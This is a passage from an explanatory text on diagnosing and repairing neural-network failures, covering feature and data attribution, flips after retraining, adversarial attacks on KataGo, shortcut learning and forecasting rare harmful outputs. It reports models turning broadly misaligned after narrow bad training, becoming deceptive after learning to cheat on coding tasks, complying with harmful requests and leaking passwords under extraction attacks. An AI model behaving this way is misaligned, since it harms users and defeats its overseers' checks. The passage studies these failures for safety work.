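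OpenAI used this method in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Its researchers compared GPT-4o before and after such training and found a feature for what they called a misaligned persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* instead examined the features that had weakened, and linked several of them to good behaviour.

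Comparing two versions requires a good version to compare with, and the features that changed most need not be the ones that cause the problem. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore looked for causes within a single model. They used prompts to which the model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one. For each feature and each token of the prompt, they estimated the feature's contribution to an answer as

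−(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − ā) · *d*)

In this formula, *a* is the list of activations at that token, ā is their average over many prompts, and *d* is the feature's direction. The gradient *g* is the rate at which the error on the answer changes with each activation. The estimate is large if the feature is more active than usual and making it more active would make the answer more likely. Subtracting the estimate for the good answer from the estimate for the bad one gives how much the feature favoured the bad answer.

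The researchers tried this on a model trained to give false health information. They used 35 pairs of answers and selected the 100 features with the largest differences. They then strengthened or weakened each feature while a model was writing, and GPT-5 graded the results. This set contained more features that changed the behaviour than the set of 100 that differed most between the faulty model and a sound one.

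They repeated the procedure with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to angry political writing, and strengthening it in a sound model increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. This is evidence against Boiten's claim that networks have no internal structure related to what they do, although one influential feature is far from a full explanation.

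The formula is an approximation because it assumes that *g* stays about the same as the feature returns to its average level. This assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a feature's effect follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), its average level is 0, and it is now at *x* = 6, where the curve is almost flat. The formula predicts that returning the feature to 0 would lower the result by about 0.015, but the real drop is about 0.50. This is why it was important to test the features by changing them.

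Finding the feature also doesn't show why the model acquired the behaviour. In the health case, the researchers knew the cause because they were using a model trained on false information. In the other case, they identified features that control the behaviour but did not trace it to anything in training.

### From internal features back to the data

Internal features can also help with data attribution. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, point out that ordinary influence methods start from the wording of one answer, so they tend to pick training examples with similar wording. They instead calculated each example's influence on an internal feature, such as one for "evil" behaviour. On four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence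 scores. A much simpler method that only checks how strongly each example activates the feature took 57 seconds instead of 1,161 for 1,000 examples, and often worked about as well as ordinary influence.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, a public language model, sometimes complied with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". An earlier version of the model refused with or without the instruction, so the fault came from the stage of training between the two versions. In that stage the model learned from 378,341 pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

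The researchers compared the fault with the training data by feeding the old and new responses to the earlier version of the model and recording the difference in its activations. They did the same with the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the same direction as the first. Some of the matching pairs had the preference the wrong way round, with the preferred answer complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. Another language model had graded the answers, and nobody had put these pairs in deliberately.

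Xiao and Aranguri then tested the diagnosis by retraining the model. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%, to 1.7%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30. A gradient-based method cost $320 and having a language model judge the pairs cost $500, and both worked less well.

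The method had also helped them discover the fault. They grouped ordinary user prompts by the training pairs each prompt resembled, without specifying what to look for. Some groups showed harmless changes, such as bold titles and longer replies to greetings, and one contained harmful requests that the new version had begun to answer. A person still had to read the groups and recognise which was a problem.

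The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the data, so the ranking narrows the search but doesn't identify which pairs caused the fault. The researchers tested only one fault this way because each test meant repeating a whole stage of training. They chose OLMo 2 because its developers publish the training data, code and intermediate versions, which few developers of competitive models do.

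## Does retraining on the failures remove them?

The obvious way to repair a failure is to add examples of it, with the right answers, to the training data and train the network further. The network then usually gets most of those examples right. The effect on other inputs is harder to control, because the same weights handle them too.

### How one correction changes other answers

The earlier two-weight network, which steers by a painted line (*x*₁) and the grass (*x*₂), shows the difficulty. It steers right if its score, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, is positive and left if it is negative. Suppose training has produced the weights (1, 2), so the grass counts twice as much as the line. On a certain bridge, the vehicle should steer right. The line indicates this (*x*₁ = 1), but the concrete barrier produces a misleading grass signal (*x*₂ = −1). The score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the vehicle steers left.

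Backpropagation corrects this by adding a multiple of the input to the weights. Adding (1, −1) once gives the weights (2, 1), and the score on the bridge becomes 2 − 1 = 1, which is right. The score of any other picture, with features *u*₁ and *u*₂, changes by

step size × (*x*₁*u*₁ + *x*₂*u*₂)

The step size here is 1. The table applies the formula to four pictures, all of which call for steering right.

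| Picture | Line, grass | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge used for the repair | 1, −1 | −1 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| An ordinary road | 1, 1 | 3 (right) | 3 (right) |
| A bridge with a faint line | 0.25, −1 | −1.75 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Roadworks with an outdated line | −1, 1 | 1 (right) | −1 (wrong) |

The ordinary road is unaffected because its two products cancel. On the second bridge, the score moves in the right direction, but not far enough. At the roadworks, where the old line points the wrong way, the network used to be right and is now wrong.

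Adding the roadworks picture to the training data would not solve this. The network gets the first bridge right only if *w*₁ is larger than *w*₂, and the roadworks only if *w*₁ is smaller, so no pair of weights gets both right. The network would need a third feature, such as traffic cones.

In a large network, the gradients of the two scores take the place of the two inputs. For a small step,

change in the other score ≈ step size × ∇*s*(corrected input) · ∇*s*(other input)

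The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products. A repair would be perfectly local only if this sum were zero for every other input. Developers can calculate it only for inputs they have collected.

### New errors after an update

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured how often an update breaks something that used to work. The negative flip rate is the share of test inputs on which this happens. A positive flip is a mistake that the update corrects, so

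new error rate = old error rate + negative flip rate − positive flip rate

The error rate can therefore fall while thousands of individual answers get worse, or stay the same while many answers change. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test pictures. If half of those differences are correct answers becoming wrong, replacing one classifier with the other would break 5.2% of the answers without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, with ResNet-152 broke about 3% of the answers.

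A more realistic update adds training data. The researchers trained one network on half of the ImageNet pictures and another on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, with a negative flip rate of 3.98%. By the formula above, the update corrected errors on 8.91% of the test pictures, so it introduced about four new errors for every nine it corrected.

Continuing to train the old network on the full data, instead of starting afresh, reduced the negative flips to 3.28%. But the error rate was then 24.92%, which means this update corrected only 6.94% of the pictures. It caused fewer negative flips mainly because it changed fewer predictions overall.

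Their countermeasure, focal distillation, adds a penalty to training for departing from the old network's outputs. For each training picture, the penalty is proportional to

(1 + 5*c*) × (distance between the two networks' outputs)

where *c* is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. The new network therefore stays close to the old one mainly where the old one was right. When Yan and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, twice on the same data, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%. The error rate barely changed, rising from 30.29% to 30.47%. Simply giving extra weight in training to the pictures that the old network got right was much less effective, leaving 5.72%.

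That test was favourable because the new network had nothing extra to learn. In the test with more data, focal distillation cut the flips from 3.98% to 2.85% but raised the error rate from 23.65% to 24.77%. It avoided about 1.1 points of new errors but gave up roughly twice as many corrections. This is worthwhile only if a new mistake does more than roughly twice as much harm as an old one that remains, which may be true when users have come to rely on certain answers.

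Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained networks, for both the old and the new version, reduced the flips further, to 1.70% in the ResNet-18 test, and also lowered the error rate. But running 16 networks for every picture takes too much computation for most large systems.

Flips are more common when an update adds new categories. A bird classifier, for example, may now mistake a species it used to recognize for one that was just added. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to shrinking margins. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Adding classes leaves less room between them, which shrinks the margin.

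Their method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training and removes it afterwards. If the bonus is 2 and a picture of an old class scores 5 for the right class and 4 for a new one, training treats the scores as 5 and 6, so it keeps raising the old class's score relative to the new one's. Once the bonus is removed, the old class wins by a wider margin. On its own, the bonus would make the network worse on the new classes, so the method also trains it to imitate the old network and a new one trained normally on all the classes, in each case only where that network is right.

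On ImageNet this reduced the flips from 9.15% to 6.09%, and on CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, from 14.04% to 9.26%. In both cases the overall error rate was slightly lower than with ordinary training. An update can therefore avoid some new errors without losing accuracy, but this one still broke about one answer in 16 on ImageNet. Flips are also easier to count for classifiers than for language models, where somebody first has to decide whether two differently worded answers are equally good.

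### A Go program that kept losing in the same way

The second bridge in the table stayed wrong because the repair did not generalize far enough. The most thorough study of this problem concerns Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, normally plays better than human professionals. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" per move is how much it searches.

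In 2023 researchers published a way to beat the Go program KataGo. They trained an opponent that leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges whether such rings are safe. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move. Human players can easily learn to defend against this attack.

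*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether training could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried this, starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The share was 0.08% at first, in December 2022, and later a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program defended well against the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents against it.

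They also tried their own repair, in nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest opponent until its results stopped improving, then trained the opponent to beat the repaired version. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results of newly trained opponents against each version.

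| Version of the program | Method of attack | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, opponent from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
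| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, same opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In February, the developer added positions from the two attacks on the December version to the training data. Another variant of the ring still beat the May 2024 version more than half the time.

The nine rounds of retraining did not do much better at moderate amounts of search. The separately trained opponent won 81% of its games at 512 visits, even though training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked. According to the project's web page *Iterated adversarial training*, this opponent first leads the program to form "bamboo joints", pairs of stones separated by two empty points. These are often good shapes in normal play but here become parts of a ring.

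The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. To people these differences are subtle, and none makes the defence much harder. The program had learned to handle the rings it had trained on, but not rings in general. One commenter on *Beyond the Board* suspected that some of the attacks might instead exploit limits on how far ahead the program looks. KataGo's developer replied that the attack with the bamboo joints and the one on the vision transformer both still used rings.

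The repair did help, though. At 4,096 visits the same opponent won only 4% of its games, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the unrepaired program. These opponents were also trained specifically to find a weakness, so their win rates don't indicate how often the program would fail against ordinary players.

A different design may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated blocks of the two kinds of network. On 24 games from the original attack, this lowered the estimated chance of the attack succeeding from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the opponent in those games had been trained against another program. Against Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer at 512 visits, the original opponent won only 2.5% of its games at first, but further training made it a winning attack.

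*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern outside Go, in a network that identifies which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. A program trained to fool the network succeeded 91.2% of the time. After the researchers retrained the network on such attacks, the same program succeeded 16.2% of the time, and attacks on the weakest point fell by 96%. When they trained the attacking program again, it found a new weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

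Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single fixed attack took little computation, so they think training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The main obstacle is finding the attacks. In their nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computation as repairing the program.

### Training that changes unrelated behaviour

A repair can also change much more of a model's behaviour than intended. In a harmless example, mentions of goblins spread from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality to its other responses. A more serious example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes its behaviour worse in general.

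Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and found that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also causes it. After training on wrong car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause emergent misalignment.

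The purpose of the code seems to matter more than the code itself. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original experiments, the effect did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational material.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the training error on a dataset of bad advice, because it makes that advice more probable. But the character also behaves badly in other ways, and the model acquires those habits too.

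*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this explanation more directly. It identified a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before the narrow training and were shared by unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Strengthening them in a model without the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

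*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that training on related web documents written by people, with stories of villains and domination, did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The form of the data therefore matters as well as its subject.

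Developers repairing a fault might train on insecure code or bad advice by accident if some of the corrections in their data were wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Those are high proportions for a carefully checked dataset.

Some of their other experiments are closer to ordinary development. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment on the main test, but they became more deceptive. GPT-4o also became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten training steps on harmless human-written text.

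The effect is easy to reverse once somebody notices it. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and retrained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%. But the health advice suppressed the insecure coding less effectively than the general misalignment, and the model retrained on it was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

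To notice such changes, developers have to test behaviour that has no obvious connection with the repair. Measurements inside the model may give an earlier warning. When 5% of the data was bad, the feature that Wang and colleagues associate with a toxic character was already more active, but their behavioural test still showed 0% misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that narrow training damaged the model's answers to some questions much more than others. The activations that a question produced before the training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. The training also shifted the activations for the test questions and the training examples in similar directions, much as the update for one bridge picture changed the score of another.

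### Trading one shortcut for another

Pomerleau's repair made his network rely on the painted line instead of the grass, but retraining could just as easily make a network replace one bad shortcut with another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built a dataset to test for this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023).

Each picture shows a car, which the network must classify as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. An object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant in town or a cow in the country, also matches it in 95%. The researchers chose the two cues independently, so both are misleading in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the training pictures.

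An ordinary network scored 97.6% on pictures with the same mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points when only the object was, and by 69.2 points when both were. It had evidently learned both shortcuts, and either could partly make up for the other.

Li and colleagues then tried methods that need to know in advance which pictures have a misleading cue. One of them discards pictures until every combination is equally common. When it was given information only about the object, it removed the network's dependence on the object, but the loss of accuracy from a misleading background grew from 15.4 points to 60.2. The background still matched the correct answer in 95% of the remaining pictures, so a network could do well by relying on it.

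Part of that increase may come from training on less data. Only one picture in 20 has a misleading object, so balancing the objects means throwing away about 90% of the data. A method that keeps all the pictures but weights them differently still roughly doubled the loss from a misleading background, to 31.4 points. This suggests that the trade-off is real but smaller than the first figure implies.

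When it had information about both cues, the discarding method kept each of the two losses below 5 points. But balancing every combination leaves only about 1% of the training pictures, and accuracy on the ordinary mixture fell to 71.1%.

The researchers also found a shortcut in ImageNet that had gone unnoticed for years. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton pictures in the standard test set do. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures cut a ResNet-50 network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network classified many unrelated objects as cartons.

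On ImageNet, most repairs for one shortcut made another somewhat worse, but the effects were much smaller than with the cars. For example, training on pictures with altered textures raised the watermark's effect on carton recognition from 30 to 36 percentage points. The ImageNet test set has 50 pictures of each class, so the difference is three pictures and could easily be chance.

*MiMu* (2025) supports the idea that shortcuts compete. It planted backgrounds and watermarks as shortcuts in training pictures and found that networks relied more on the background than on the watermark. They relied on the background less when the data contained both shortcuts than when it was the only one. It seems plausible that removing the watermark would make such a network rely more on the background again. For language models, the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists the interaction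 of several shortcuts as a question for future research.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to train separate final layers on top of one shared network, one on the original pictures, one on pictures with swapped backgrounds and one on pictures with swapped objects. An additional classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture resembles and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. On the car pictures, this reduced the accuracy losses to 2.1 points for a misleading background, 2.7 for a misleading object and 5.9 for both, while accuracy on the ordinary mixture was still 96.7%. The method worked very well here, but it requires somebody to know what the shortcuts are and how to alter them, so it could not have helped with ImageNet's watermark before anyone had noticed it.

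### The case for retraining

Retraining on known failures can still be worthwhile. In Yan and colleagues' test with more data, the update fixed more than twice as many answers as it broke. A developer who cares mainly about the average error rate should usually accept such an update, especially if the new mistakes are no more serious than the old ones.

Developers can also limit forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new examples. The simplest precaution is to mix old training data with the new. Tseng and colleagues did this in their nine rounds of repair. In each round, 18% of the training games were against the latest opponent. In the rest, the program played itself to preserve its general skill. The stored games also included those from all earlier rounds. With at least 16 visits per move, each repaired version could typically still beat the opponents from every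 previous round.

Tseng and colleagues think the stored games explain this, but they did not repeat the experiment without them. Their opponents also kept beating earlier versions of the program even though the games from earlier rounds had dropped out of their training data, so a skill can sometimes survive without continued training on the old examples.

The proportions in the mixture are a matter of judgement. KataGo's developer used ring positions in well under 1% of training games, because the program is mainly meant to play ordinary Go well. Tseng and colleagues used a far higher proportion and were willing to accept weaker ordinary play for better protection.

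## How much testing does it take to find a rare failure?

A repaired network may well pass every test its developers run. They can then use a short calculation to put an upper limit on how often it fails.

Suppose the network fails on a share *p* of inputs and the developers try *n* inputs, chosen independently. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

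(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, developers who see no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. A system with a higher rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such sets of *n* tests. After 10,000 tests without a failure, for example, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If a chatbot answers a billion queries a day, that could mean 300,000 failures a day. To show that it fails at most once a day on average, developers would need three billion tests without a failure. If they see one failure in *n* tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

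The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from the deployment distribution. Pomerleau's network could have passed thousands of tests on grassy highway, but those tests would not have shown how often it failed at bridges. The deployment distribution can also change when people learn of a weakness. KataGo could win thousands of games against ordinary players and still lose nearly every game to an opponent that knows how to surround a ring. The rule also applies to only one version of a network. Retraining can break answers that were right, so tests passed by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

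### Flight software and driverless cars

Engineers had run into this problem with ordinary software. In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because they would require far too much testing. Suppose a flight-control program must fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries.

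Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected two ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the record of failures as programmers find and fix bugs, but this still takes too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently. If each of two programs fails on one input in 100,000, both would then fail on only one in 10 billion. But testing that assumption directly would require measuring how often they fail together, which again takes billions of tests.

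Ashmore is less pessimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Much depends on the target failure rate. If one failure in 1,000 uses is acceptable, 3,000 tests without a failure are enough.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock made a similar argument about driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, one benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers at the time. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least this safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive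 that far.

Measuring the death rate accurately takes much longer. The random error in a count of *k* deaths is about √*k*, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate. Estimating it to within 5%, which might be necessary if the cars were only slightly safer than people, would take about 140 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's own estimates for deaths and injuries range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. They calculated that the fleets of 2016 would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

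### Forecasting failures that never occurred in testing

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed. Developers can learn more from the same tests if they also measure how close the system came to failing.

Language models normally choose each word at random, according to probabilities they calculate, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it instead chose words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

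Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. For each test query, they measure the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises with *p*. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, and a probability of 50% gives 0.4.

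The next step uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the logarithm of *S* then falls in a nearly straight line at high scores:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

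They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. About one query in *n* should exceed the score at which *S* = 1/*n*, which is

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The printed formula has the wrong sign in front of *b*. With the sign corrected, it gives roughly the highest score to expect among *n* queries. For example, if the highest score in a test of 1,000 queries is −1.5 and the tenth highest is −2.0, every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the expected highest score.

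| Number of queries | Expected highest score | Probability of the behaviour for that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would very probably have seen no failures. Yet a deployment of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that the model answers badly about a fifth of the time.

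To test the method, Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used some of the requests for testing and others to represent deployment. Drawing thousands of answers to every request would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from its output probabilities.

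Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations tried, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34%.

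A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions as its instructions varied. Those forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

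Developers may also want to know the chance of at least one failure anywhere in a deployment. With one answer per query, this is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

and it can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The method fits a line through ten points, so its result depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular chatbot's deployment may be millions of times the size. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so they did not study what happens when users start asking for different things.

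### Why a forecast can be too low

A small test may lack a rare kind of query that a large deployment contains, even when both sets come from the same distribution. The forecast is then too low because the ten scores that determine the line all come from common kinds of query, so the line extends the tail of those kinds only (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*).

In the example above, suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to a kind that the model answers badly 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of including none of them, but a deployment of 100,000 will include about five. The forecast would then put the chance of a bad response to the worst query at 19% instead of 90%. Estimating the missing mass would not correct this, because it shows only how common unseen kinds of query are.

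Schwarzer and Niekum show that, for many distributions, the error of the forecast has three main parts:

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ noise + curvature − effect of missing kinds

Having only a few scores makes the forecast noisy, and with ten the noise tends to make it too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on how the true tail bends away from a straight line. A missing high-risk kind can only make the forecast too low.

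This also happened with real queries. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

If the test and the deployment come from different distributions, the error can be even larger. Two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures but have very different extremes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this gap has no upper limit if the deployment is large enough.

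### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's scores on common inputs contain little information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula cannot solve this problem, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, compare it with the highest scores in the deployment, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error.

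A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for instance if its risk on common inputs rises to match its risk on rare ones. In one trial, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore discards any correction that would raise an input's risk score.

In the main language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, had instructions never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the messages trying to extract it were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test of 44 messages usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. For passwords that the model had not been trained on, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of nearly eight. Simply training the model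 to leak less and correcting the forecast without changing the model each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. The new method and the simpler training both made leaks less likely, by about 40 orders of magnitude in the worst case, so the new method's advantage was that it made leaks more predictable.

The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, where a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The method did better only after the researchers also corrected the forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

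On the toxic WildChat messages, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A later version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages.

Training might also lower a model's measured risk without making the model safer. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so the trained model could still have leaked the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

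These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. More importantly, the training data included examples of the rare, dangerous kinds of input. The method can make failures on those kinds easier to forecast from a small test that lacks them, but there is no evidence that it helps with kinds also missing from the training data.

### Estimating the probability of a very rare output

Developers may instead want to know how often a particular bad output will occur. When the output is too rare to measure by ordinary sampling, Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) calls this problem low probability estimation. They tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top choice for the next one, using three tiny language models and simple inputs made of tokens drawn independently of one another. The true probabilities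 were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion samples, but each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If *p*(*x*) is an input's real probability and *q*(*x*) its probability under the new distribution, then

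probability of the event = average over inputs drawn from *q* of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not)

For example, suppose a model fails on half of the inputs that contain a certain word and on no others. The word appears in one input in a million. A tester who puts the word in half of the test inputs must weight each input containing it by 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. Of 1,000 inputs, about 500 will contain the word and 250 will cause a failure. The estimate is 250 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in two million, which is the true failure rate. Ordinary sampling would need about two million inputs to produce a single failure. But the tester first has to discover which word triggers the failures.

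Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't require an example of the event. The best of these records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, this gives more than four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that produces the target token. The method treats the two parts as independent, although it only ensures that they are uncorrelated.

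Importance sampling gave the better estimates overall, but it can fail completely when inputs that produce the rare output are hard to find. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The comparison also depends on how researchers score the estimates. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

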